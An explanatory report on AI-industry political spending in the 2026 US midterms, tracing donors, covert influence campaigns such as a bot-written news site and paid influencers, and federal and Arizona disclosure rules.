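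The evidence suggests that the Brockmans gave their own money, for reasons connected with OpenAI, to a group that an OpenAI executive had helped set up. It does not show that OpenAI paid or runs the network.

If Brockman's gift counts as OpenAI's, then by the same standard Dario Amodei's $1 million to the Public First super PAC counts as Anthropic's, even though Anthropic has barred its own gifts from election use. The Brockmans gave 25 times as much as Amodei. Treating every employee's donation as the employer's would also lead to the odd result that OpenAI is funding both sides. Stan reports that some OpenAI staff announced in July 2026 that they would jointly give over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future.

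### Perplexity, Meta and Innovation Council Action

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave to Leading the Future through a separate entity. The gift appears to be the $100,000 that Citation Needed attributes to an AI company. Brockman can argue that he is separate from OpenAI, with his own money and possibly different views. A company that pays through another entity can't make that argument if it supplied the money and decided where it should go, because the company is then the original source, whatever name appears in the disclosure report. A reader who doesn't recognise the entity's name would miss the connection, although a gift this small makes little difference to who funds the network.

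Meta's role leaves much less room for dispute because the company itself openly funds its super PACs. There is no need to decide whether an executive was acting privately or guess what a nonprofit's donors intended. Viewers of the super PACs' ads still have to look up the funder, since names such as Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow mention neither Meta nor AI. Meta's openness about these groups also does not show what else it might fund.

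Innovation Council Action, the 501(c)(4) led by Taylor Budowich, has announced plans for $100 million but has named no donors. The figure is a goal, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it the group has raised. The group can score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda without reporting to the FEC, so its tax return may be the first public evidence of its income.

The table compares what donors and groups announced with what the public can check.

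| | Announced | Received | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future | $50 million | $25 million (September 2025) | |
| Leading the Future network's super PACs | $100 million (August 2025) | About $76 million (listed in early December 2026) | $37.6 million on independent expenditures (early December 2026) |
| Build American AI | $50 million for data-centre campaigns (September 2026) | Total not known | Total not known |
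| Innovation Council Action | $100 million | Not known | Not known |

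## How did reporters trace campaigns that did not name their sponsor?

A voter who sees a Think Big advertisement can look up the group's donors. But someone who watches a lifestyle influencer talk about China, or reads an article on an unfamiliar news site, may not realise that anyone paid for the message, so they have no sponsor's name to look up. In the first half of 2026, reporters investigated four campaigns that did not name their sponsor. They linked three to the Leading the Future network and traced the fourth to OpenAI.

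The evidence varies in strength, even within a single investigation. A finding is documented if a record, a message or the sponsor's own statement establishes it. It is strongly inferred if several independent clues point to it and no ordinary explanation fits them equally well. It is circumstantial if the clues fit it but also fit other explanations.

### The influencers

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, learned of the first campaign when she was offered money to spread a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She wrote about it for WIRED in May 2026, as Obsolete recounts. The marketing agency SM4 was running the campaign for Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network.

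SM4 had begun approaching creators on TikTok and Instagram in April, according to *The Influence Machine*, an essay on Substack. The agency offered $5,000 a video and wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, especially those who made lifestyle and family content. Build American AI supplied a brief with sample scripts, some about China taking American jobs, and one ended with the creator declaring "I'm Team USA!!!" The suggested topics also included data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

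An agency offered influencers money to promote Build American AI's message, and the brief came from Build American AI itself. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) had described the nonprofit as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future before the nonprofit's first advertising campaign, so nobody had to uncover that connection.

The evidence is weakest in connecting the offers to what viewers saw. *The Influence Machine* says that the campaign did not disclose its funding and that viewers would have taken the videos for the creators' personal opinions. They probably would have, since the campaign was meant to be subtle. But an offer and a script do not show how many creators accepted, what each of them posted or how much the nonprofit spent. Also, an agency employee stated the campaign's aim and may have put it more bluntly than the client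 would have.

*The Influence Machine* reports that a Republican operative replied when Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment. OpenAI's statement to WIRED denied that the company was connected to the nonprofit but did not deny the campaign.

The offer to Lorenz gave reporters direct evidence that an earlier investigation lacked. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, had published suspiciously similar posts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similarities suggested coordination, but people also repeat each other's arguments without being paid, or work from a campaigner's talking points. The headline included the question of whether the influencers were "getting paid to kill it". Johnston had no offer, contract or influencer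 willing to talk, so the evidence of payment was circumstantial.

### The Wire by Acutus

Tyler Johnston, who wrote that article, runs The Midas Project. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes the group as an AI safety nonprofit. It publishes Model Republic, where Johnston's investigations appear. It is also an advocacy group that takes a side in the dispute over AI rules.

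In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, forwarded an email to Johnston, who wrote about it in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. The email came from a generic address, and in it a reporter named Michael Chen asked for comment on a story about a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen had already written the headline, framed the story in loaded terms and offered only a written Q&A. Johnston reports searching for Chen and finding no one of that name publicly associated with the site.

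#### How Johnston showed that software wrote the articles

Johnston ran the email through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it classified the email as fully AI-generated. He then checked all 94 articles that Acutus had published since its launch on 29 December 2025. Pangram classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as written by people.

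AI detectors make mistakes, and one result for a short email proves little. Pangram claims that it almost never mistakes human writing for AI, which Johnston considers credible. The result for the whole site, where Pangram flagged 91 of 94 articles, does not depend on that claim. Even a much worse detector, which wrongly flagged one human article in 20, would have flagged only about five of the 94 by mistake.

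The site's code provided better evidence. Acutus sent every visitor's browser a file that included parts of its private editing system, such as a box for "AI Background Context", a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions to an "AI interviewer". A public address on the site also returned its whole database of stories and a log of an automated reviewer's checks on each one. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 stories as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway. The typical review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last.

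The code, the logs and the scan show that AI wrote most of the articles. Chen was very likely software too. The code refers to a "reporter agent" that submits interviews, which would explain why Calvin could not speak to Chen by phone. Other people had answered interview requests. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he called "a production of a number of independent journalists".

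#### From the website to a consultancy

Acutus named no owner, editor or reporter. Johnston looked for people who had promoted it and found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Because hardly anyone had heard of Acutus, people who shared its articles were more likely to have some connection with it than people who share articles from a popular news site.

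The articles' subjects also overlapped with the firm's business. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and a surprising number of the stories covered New Hampshire and Maine. One article quoted Hynes praising the New Hampshire governor for cutting red tape in housing. The state's home builders' association is a Novus client. The article did not mention any link between the firm and the site.

The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, is another client. In January, Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices for insurers. Ten days later, President Trump signed a reform that PhRMA wanted. The site's internal log listed "PhRMA statements" as a source for the article, but the published version quoted no one from PhRMA.

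Johnston concluded that Novus appeared to run the site. Clues from different sources strongly support this inference, but Johnston had no ownership record, invoice or admission. Another firm could have run Acutus while Novus used it for its own clients. Hynes had co-founded a New Hampshire news outlet with other Republican operatives in 2010, so he had run a politically connected publication before, but this is only weak evidence about who ran Acutus.

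#### From the consultancy to Leading the Future

The evidence for the last step was the weakest. Novus's website lists Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's head, Zac Moffatt, co-leads Leading the Future. About 15% of the Acutus articles concerned AI, and they criticised Anthropic and state AI laws, as the network does. The site had also sought out a lawyer at Encode, one of the network's opponents.

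A client list doesn't show what a firm did for each client. Targeted Victory works for many campaigns and could have hired a New Hampshire firm for something unrelated to AI. Many people outside the network also oppose state AI laws. Johnston allowed for these possibilities by writing that "if I'm right", the super PAC "may be using Acutus", although his headline called the group OpenAI's super PAC and said it appeared to be funding the site.

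Leading the Future's reply then provided evidence, which Johnston lacked, that one of the group's contractors had used Acutus. In a post on X, which Obsolete quotes, the group said that it did not use the platform and had not known about it before the article. It added that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The post does not show that the group knew of or consented to this use.

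The statement did not name the vendor, say what it had used the site for, or say whether any of the network's money had paid for articles. Leading the Future may have learned of the site from Johnston's article, as it says. A client can pay a consultancy for "media outreach" without asking how the consultancy does it, and the consultancy may hire someone else. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* points out that such chains give clients a ready excuse that may still be true.

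Later accounts were less cautious than Johnston's. Plagiarism Today wrote that "massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms" had backed the site, and Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor. Neither offered evidence beyond Johnston's article and the reply. If Leading the Future was a customer, it was probably one of several, because most of the articles served other interests, including cryptocurrency firms, natural gas companies and Republican Senate campaigns. The site also had almost no readers. It stopped publishing new articles once the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today.

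Johnston had reasons to look for a link to the AI industry. He leads an advocacy group, his tip came from another one, and he says the same political operation had targeted him through an anonymous X account. A commenter on the article thought Model Republic should disclose its own funding. These interests matter most for the claim that the super PAC was behind the articles, which depends much more on Johnston's judgement than the other findings do. Anyone could have opened the site's code or read Novus's client list, and Leading the Future confirmed the part about its vendor.

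### The paired X accounts

Johnston and Lorenz then jointly investigated two anonymous X accounts that appeared to belong to opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away. The reporters connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete.

John Doomer's posts were often violent. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", and another compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a caterpillar that murders insects. The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman's property. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane and other industry insiders blamed the "incendiary rhetoric" of "doomers" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If people in the network ran John Doomer, some of the rhetoric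 the industry blamed on its critics came from its own side. That would not connect the account to the attack, and Obsolete offers no evidence that the attacker had seen the account's posts.

One clue was who shared the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says almost the only people sharing the material were affiliated with Leading the Future. It names Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI. This is the same kind of evidence as Hynes's posts about Acutus, with the same limits. People who share an obscure account's posts probably heard about it somewhere, but they may have just found the posts funny.

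The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, also makes two different claims about the accounts. It says in its headline that Leading the Future was funding them, but in its summary of the investigation it says they were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The second claim could be true without the first, because a consultant who works for the network could run an abusive account in the evenings, without pay or permission. To show that the network was responsible, a reporter would need evidence such as a contract, a payment or a message giving instructions.

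Obsolete and the Tech Oversight Project relay only circumstantial evidence that the network was responsible for the accounts. If one operator ran accounts on both sides, that would be more serious than running an anonymous account on one side, because someone who sincerely held either view would have little reason to promote both. Neither publication reports a reply from Build American AI about the accounts. OpenAI did not answer Obsolete's questions.

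Obsolete also reports that Johnston found sexualised bot accounts, all named Melanie, boosting posts by groups that Leading the Future backs. This is even weaker evidence of who paid, because anyone can pay for bots to boost someone else's posts.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's sponsorship of the fourth campaign was already on the public record when the reporting began. On 1 April 2026, the San Francisco Standard revealed that some of the campaign's supporters had not known about the sponsorship.

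The campaign grew out of a fight over children's use of chatbots in California. In 2025 lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed a bill co-sponsored by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 the two groups merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The act would have required companies to check users' ages and barred advertising aimed at children.

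Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition the day before, according to Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company that summarized the Standard's reporting. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort.

Two weeks later, OpenAI filed a form with the state. The *Statement of Members* (2026), signed on 22 January, gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. Anyone who found the form could learn who the sponsor was, but not how much it had given. The $61 billion listed on the form appears to be a parent company's stake in the OpenAI subsidiary that filed it, not a donation.

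Mysterium VPN says that the coalition's February emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and that neither the coalition's home page nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. By March, Common Sense and OpenAI had put the ballot measure on hold and were negotiating with legislators. The coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called vague but fairly uncontroversial. At least two groups withdrew after they learned who was funding the coalition.

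Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* reports that the Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond when Gizmodo asked about its involvement. The article also quotes the leader of one nonprofit, whom the Standard did not name, describing "a very grimy feeling". The leader did not accuse the organisers of "outright lying" but called their emails "pretty misleading".

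Other groups knew that OpenAI was involved. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy organisation, joined child-safety advocates in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. They argued that it would protect the company rather than children, partly by limiting families' ability to sue. EPIC published its account of the letter on 17 March, the day the coalition launched publicly.

A group that had followed the ballot fight could connect the coalition with OpenAI, while one that only received the email might not. State records included the sponsor in the committee's full name, but the coalition used the short version in public. People who thought they were hearing from a child-safety group had little reason to search campaign-finance records before replying. Press coverage did not always make the connection clear. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the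 coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A viewer could have taken that to mean the coalition already existed without the company.

OpenAI's sponsorship and the absence of its name from the coalition's outreach are both documented. The evidence is weakest on intent. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group, which implies that OpenAI set out to deceive. But OpenAI announced its support for the measure in a press release with Common Sense, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to conceal that support. Still, its name was missing from the emails, the home page and the list of members, where prospective partners were most likely to look. An oversight could explain one of those omissions more easily than all three. Together they strongly suggest that someone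 preferred not to lead with OpenAI's name, though the evidence does not show who made that decision.

In three of the four cases, the people behind the campaign exposed it by asking outsiders for help. They wanted an influencer's audience, a lawyer's comments or a nonprofit's endorsement, and each request gave someone a reason to ask who was behind the campaign. The X accounts could operate without outside help, which may be why the evidence about them is the weakest.

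| Campaign | Documented | Strongly inferred | Circumstantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencers | An agency offered creators money on behalf of Build American AI | Viewers of the resulting videos were not told who paid | |
| The Wire by Acutus | AI wrote most articles; a Leading the Future vendor used the site | Novus ran the site; "Michael Chen" was software | Leading the Future knowingly paid for articles |
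| Paired X accounts | | | People in the network ran the accounts; the network paid for them |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI sponsored it; outreach to child-safety groups left OpenAI out | The omission was deliberate | |

### Investigations of the safety side

Reporters have also investigated AI safety groups, but much of that reporting, such as Politico's article on the Horizon fellows, has examined the funding of organisations that operate under their own names. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer covered "doomer" influencers and the movement's wealthy donors. It noted that two of them, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment, and Tallinn did not respond.

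*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published by Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, is closer to the four cases because it alleges that "AI doomsayers" used effective altruist money to build a fake grassroots movement on the right. Its example is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a series of organised meetings. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions.

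Dossier weakens its own charge by accepting that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine. It says the organisers "harvested" views that these people already held. Most political coalitions do that, and people who put their own names to a statement they agree with are not fake supporters. The declaration would resemble the California coalition if the signatories had not known who was paying for the meetings.

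No safety-side equivalent of Acutus or the paired X accounts is publicly known, possibly because safety groups do not use such methods. They may also have less need for them, because polls show that most Americans already worry about AI, so a safety group can find real people who share its views. The largest safety funders also publish many of their grants, which leaves reporters less to uncover about who is paying.

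The other reason is that some of the people looking were already focused on the AI industry. Johnston worked on two of the four investigations, and his organisation exists to scrutinise AI companies, not their critics. Encode, which supplied the tip about Acutus, is also on the safety side. Lorenz had no such role, but she found the influencer campaign because its recruiters happened to approach her. The industry has allies with the money and motive to investigate safety groups just as hard, and some critics of the safety movement do investigate it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, for example, mapped safety groups, but she was tracing grants, and a grant database would not reveal a fake reporter or an anonymous account.

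## Where did tracing stop, and which rules would carry it further?

Anyone who traces the AI networks' money through FEC reports eventually reaches a name that explains little, such as a company with no website or a nonprofit that does not publish its donors. Sometimes a more useful name is disclosed, but only after the election. Much of this secrecy was lawful, but when outsiders suspected a violation, the FEC could not investigate because it had too few members to act for most of the 2026 election cycle.

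| What the public can't see | Unlawful if proved | Lawful but opaque | Rule that would go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work for a super PAC | Naming only a shell company that passes the payments on | Naming an independent vendor that hires subcontractors | Report large payments to subcontractors |
| Whose money a nonprofit gave to a super PAC | Giving to the nonprofit on the understanding that it will pass the money on | Giving to the nonprofit without conditions | Make nonprofits name the donors behind their election money |
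| Who gave just before an election | Reporting the gift after the legal deadline | Giving after 14 October 2026, so that the name comes out in December | Report large late gifts within a day or two |

### Hidden payees

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission, the Leading the Future network's super PACs for Democratic and Republican races. Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million and paid 96.8% of it to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4.4 million. According to the complaint, 94.4% went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, counting only independent expenditures. With overhead included, Summit's share was about 95%.

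Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, about six weeks before the super PACs began buying ads, and both used the address of a mail centre in Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. Lantern's only known client was Think Big. Summit also worked for American Mission Florida, a state committee that Leading the Future funded and that supported Byron Donalds for governor.

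The super PACs reported buying almost everything a campaign needs from these two companies. Lantern received about $600,000 for polling, plus payments for research, direct mail, text messages, and television and online ads. The reports don't show which pollster conducted the polls or which firm made the ads.

The list of payments attached to the complaint also shows that Think Big paid Lantern $266,025 and $170,025 for polling, $20,025 three times for strategy advice, and $25 once as a "payment processing fee". The larger sums look like round-number invoices plus a $25 bank charge. That would fit a company forwarding other firms' bills, but Lantern could just as well have added the charge to its own bills.

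Vendors' names help outsiders check whether a super PAC is independent of a candidate, because a consultant who works for both can carry plans from one to the other. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests possible, less serious motives for hiding the names. Vendors may not want the public to know that they work against AI regulation, or they may fear that politicians will punish them for working with both parties.

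#### The legal argument

A super PAC that pays someone more than $200 in a year must report the recipient's name and the date, amount and purpose of each payment, but it usually doesn't have to report whom the recipient then pays. The FEC said so in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, which had hired a media firm. The opinion relied on the facts that the firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, that the two had negotiated as independent parties, and that the firm expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit don't meet these conditions and that the super PACs should therefore have named the firms that did the work.

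The FEC has enforced this duty before. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying for automated phone calls through his media firm because the company that made them had links to the white supremacist David Duke. The media firm had no part in the calls. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its vendors to pay an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, for his support. The vendor neither directed his work nor controlled the money.

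In both of those cases the FEC knew who the hidden payee was, but Campaign Legal Center does not know whom Lantern and Summit paid. It acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether they have their own officers or employees. Its evidence that they are not independent is circumstantial, though fairly strong. Two unrelated agencies would be unlikely to register on the same day, use the same kind of address and serve only the two halves of one network. But even if the network set up both companies, they could still have chosen and supervised subcontractors.

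That possibility matters because some commissioners have applied a narrower test. In 2022 three Republicans voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC, formerly Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committee. They thought a committee had to name a subcontractor only if the first recipient was "merely a conduit" for the money. Under that test, the super PACs might not have had to name their subcontractors if Lantern and Summit did real management work. Campaign Legal Center considers the test legally wrong, and its appeal over the dismissal was still pending when it filed the new complaint.

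The super PACs deny wrongdoing, and the complaint doesn't seem to have changed how the network pays its vendors. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reported in late October that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Think Big and American Mission had reported $35 million in independent expenditures by early December, so most of the network's advertising money probably went through these corporations.

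#### A rule on subcontractors

The FEC could end the argument about who counts as independent by requiring committees to report all large payments to subcontractors. Campaign Legal Center petitioned for a wider rule in 2021. The petition later hurt the group's cause, because the three commissioners who dismissed the MAGA PAC complaint cited it as a sign that the existing law was uncertain.

The main objection is the paperwork. An advertising agency pays film crews, editors, printers and television stations, and a committee would have to collect all those bills and publish prices the agency might prefer to keep private. A threshold of $10,000 or more would deal with much of this, because a polling contract costs far more than a courier. Vendors would also be somewhat more exposed to clients who dislike their other work, but every firm a super PAC pays directly already accepts that risk.

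### Hidden original sources

Readers can often trace a company named in a super PAC's report to a person. American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale appears to control. When the donor is a 501(c)(4), the public trail usually ends there, as it does with the $24.3 million that Public First Action had given its super PACs by 30 September 2026.

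#### The AI groups' share

Public First Action's transfers were a small part of the dark money in the 2026 midterms. Waldman (2026) notes in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms* that the New York Times had counted about $1 billion by September. Shaw (2026), in *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress*, put the figure at $642 million or more on 9 September, but counted only what nonprofits had given to political committees. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, also counted nonprofits' own election spending and used reports filed up to about two weeks before the vote.

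The $24.3 million equals about 2.4% of the Times's total and 1.7% of Legum's. The Leading the Future super PACs add almost nothing to either, because nearly all their money came from donors named in FEC reports, not from nonprofits. But these counts leave out much of what Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does. Legum's total excludes online ads and mail that do not expressly tell people how to vote. It also excludes television and radio ads of that kind if they ran more than 60 days before the general election. If Build American AI really had $50 million for its data-centre campaigns and spent it all on such ads, the spending would be about twice what Public First Action gave its super PACs, and none of it would appear in Legum's total.

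The AI networks also accounted for a small part of total election spending. Together they had made about $64 million in independent expenditures by early December, while super PACs and similar committees of all kinds had spent $7.4 billion by late October, according to Legum. But the AI networks put about a third of their money into one race, the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, so voters there saw far more AI money than the national figures suggest.

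#### The DISCLOSE Act

Democrats in Congress have proposed a federal remedy, the DISCLOSE Act, in several versions since 2010. The House passed it that year, but Senate Republicans blocked it then and again in September 2022, when a vote to take it up failed 49–49. The act would have exposed many donors on the Democrats' own side, since most dark money in the 2024 federal races supported Democrats, as Waldman points out.

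Under recent versions of the bill, a nonprofit, company or union that spent more than $10,000 on federal campaigns in an election cycle would have to report the spending within 24 hours and name every donor of $10,000 or more. Money given to another group for campaign spending would also count. Each organisation in a chain would therefore have to name its own donors, so a reader could follow the reports back to a person or company.

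The bill has two important exceptions. An organisation can pay for its campaign work from a separate account and name only the people who gave to that account. It can also leave out donors who told it in writing not to use their gifts for campaigns, if it agrees and keeps that money separate.

If the DISCLOSE Act had been law, Public First Action would have owed its first report at Christmas 2025, when it gave its super PACs $50,000. It would have had to name the large donors whose money was available for elections. It could have left out Anthropic, the only donor now publicly known, if the written terms bar the use of the company's gifts for elections, as Anthropic says they do, and the nonprofit kept those gifts in a separate account.

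#### Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act

Arizona voters approved a stricter law, the Voters' Right to Know Act, in November 2022, with 72% in favour. It applies to state and local campaigns. A group that spends more than $50,000 on campaign advertising and related work in statewide races, or $25,000 in other races, must report the original source of contributions above $5,000. That source must be a person who gave their own money or a business that gave its income, so the group cannot just name an intermediary.

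Under the Act, if a recipient asks in writing, an organisation that gave it more than $5,000 has 10 days to say whose money it passed on. Before a group spends a donor's money on campaigns, it must tell the donor and allow 21 days to opt out. Its advertisements must name the three largest original sources of its money.

Suppose Ms Hale, the invented donor, gives $2 million to the Sensible Technology Alliance, and the Alliance gives $1.5 million to the Lakeside Voters Fund for ads about a race for governor of Arizona. Arizona's law requires the Fund to ask the Alliance whose money it was and then report Hale. If Hale had opted out, the Alliance could not have passed her money on. If the race were for Congress, the DISCLOSE Act would instead require the Alliance to file its own report naming her. A reader would need two reports to find her name under the federal bill but only one under Arizona's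 law, and a viewer might see her name in the ad itself.

Donors' names in the ads would be especially useful with AI groups, because their ads give so few hints about who is behind them. Koltai found a Think Big ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, had "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads, and neither mentioned AI. The Public First network also adapted its ads to each party's voters. The Intercept (2026) reported that splitting an operation by party can obscure the source of the money and attract donors who want to support only one party.

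Two conservative groups, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, challenged the Act under the state constitution. A trial judge dismissed their case, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2024, and the groups went to the Arizona Supreme Court. A federal judge dismissed a separate challenge by Americans for Prosperity in March 2024, and that group also appealed. Republican legislative leaders brought another case over the powers the Act gives the state commission that enforces it.

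#### Whose dollars moved?

Besides the constitutional objections in these cases, tracing has a practical problem. If 40 people each gave the Alliance $100,000 and it passed on $1.5 million, nobody can say whose dollars it sent. Unless the Alliance used a separate account, the DISCLOSE Act would require it to name all 40, including some who gave for research and might dislike the ads. Arizona's opt-out protects those donors, but the Alliance has to write to all of them and then wait, which could be a serious handicap in the last weeks of a campaign. Under either system, a nonprofit that expects to fund campaigns can avoid most of the trouble by asking donors at the start whether it may use their money for elections.

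Neither law would cover all the hidden money around AI policy. Build American AI could still keep its donors private when it pays for a data-centre ad that mentions no candidate or ballot measure. The influencers' videos about Chinese AI would also fall outside both laws if they mentioned neither. Extending the laws to all issue advertising would cover these campaigns, but also any charity or local group that advertises against a government policy, which makes the case for donor privacy much stronger.

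Online advertising about candidates is easier to deal with, because Congress could apply the rules that already cover television ads just before an election. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes growing use of unregulated online spending to hide funders. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) calls for the same rules for online and television ads. This change alone would mostly reveal which groups bought the ads, because the television rules require groups to name only donors who gave for that kind of advertising.

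### Names that come out after the vote

Super PACs did not have to name donors who gave after 14 October 2026 until a month after the general election. Outside groups delayed visible moves until after 14 October to avoid detection, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026). The December reports revealed many of those moves but not all the donors who paid for them.

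In one case, a group of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the campaign reported receiving at least $26 million from a nonprofit formed only weeks before. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), which quotes the Times, reports that a watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit. Donors may lawfully wait until 15 October to give, but using a new nonprofit to pass on someone else's gift is illegal if the donor and the nonprofit agreed on it beforehand.

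The Times passages that Political Wire quotes do not link any AI group to either practice. Leading the Future received its known large gifts by February 2026, so voters could see those donors' names long before November. Building the Future, the network's newest super PAC, is harder to judge because the public trackers listed its spending but no money raised. Its money may have arrived after the end of September, or the trackers may not have been updated, so the missing figures are not evidence of deliberate timing.

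October also mattered less to the AI networks than to many other groups, because they had already spent most of their money. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, as Sledge found. The bigger disclosure gap for them came before the primaries. In New York, because of that gap, the public could not see the Anthropic employees' gifts to the Public First super PAC until three weeks after the vote. The delay was lawful, and there is no evidence that the donors planned it.

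Lead Left PAC, a new super PAC, has used this gap more aggressively. It spent more than $2.4 million on ads in Democratic primaries and timed its activity so that its donors would stay unknown until those primaries were over. Campaign Legal Center says that this is "not currently prohibited". Its complaint covers only Lead Left's payments, which went to two newly formed companies, much as Think Big's and American Mission's did.

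Candidates already have to report gifts of $1,000 or more within 48 hours if they arrive in the last 20 days before an election. Congress could close much of the gap by applying this rule to super PACs, for primaries as well as general elections. Super PACs already report large advertising purchases that quickly, so they have staff who can meet the deadline. They would make some mistakes, as Jobs and Democracy did in its spending reports, but they could correct them later.

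The rule would have two weaknesses. A donor could promise $5 million in October and pay in November, while the super PAC bought its ads on credit, so the rule would have to cover promises too. And if the late donor was a nonprofit, voters would learn only the nonprofit's name. Without a law like the DISCLOSE Act, they would have learned little from a faster report of the $26 million.

### An FEC that could not act

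The FEC has six seats, and at least four commissioners must agree before it can take enforcement action, make a rule or issue a formal opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission*. It lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the commission had only two members, both Democrats. President Trump had fired a third Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, and the Republican members had resigned.

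The agency's staff still reviewed campaign-finance reports, accepted complaints and recommended whether to pursue them, according to the FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*. The public could therefore still see the reports on which most tracing depends. But nobody could authorise a new investigation or penalise a violation. The commission also couldn't issue opinions, so a super PAC that was unsure how to report its subcontractors couldn't get a formal answer.

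Unresolved cases accumulated at the FEC. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported a backlog of at least 195 enforcement matters in early March 2026. Greenwood put it at more than 300 on 7 December, with about a third close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

The complaint about Think Big and American Mission was filed a year after the FEC lost its quorum, so the commissioners could not have voted on it by 7 December. Any formal reply from the super PACs is confidential, because federal law generally keeps these cases secret until the FEC closes them. The FEC has until late 2030 to seek penalties for the earliest payments, made in December 2025, so this complaint isn't among those about to expire.

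This supports an interviewee's argument in NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* that people who break the law while the commission lacks a quorum can still face a case later. He put the time limit at seven years, but Greenwood reports five for civil penalties. A later case can punish a violation, but it does not help people who have already voted. The FEC settled the Jenkins case more than five years after his Senate race, and the Bachmann case took about as long. At that pace, voters would learn in 2031 who worked for Think Big.

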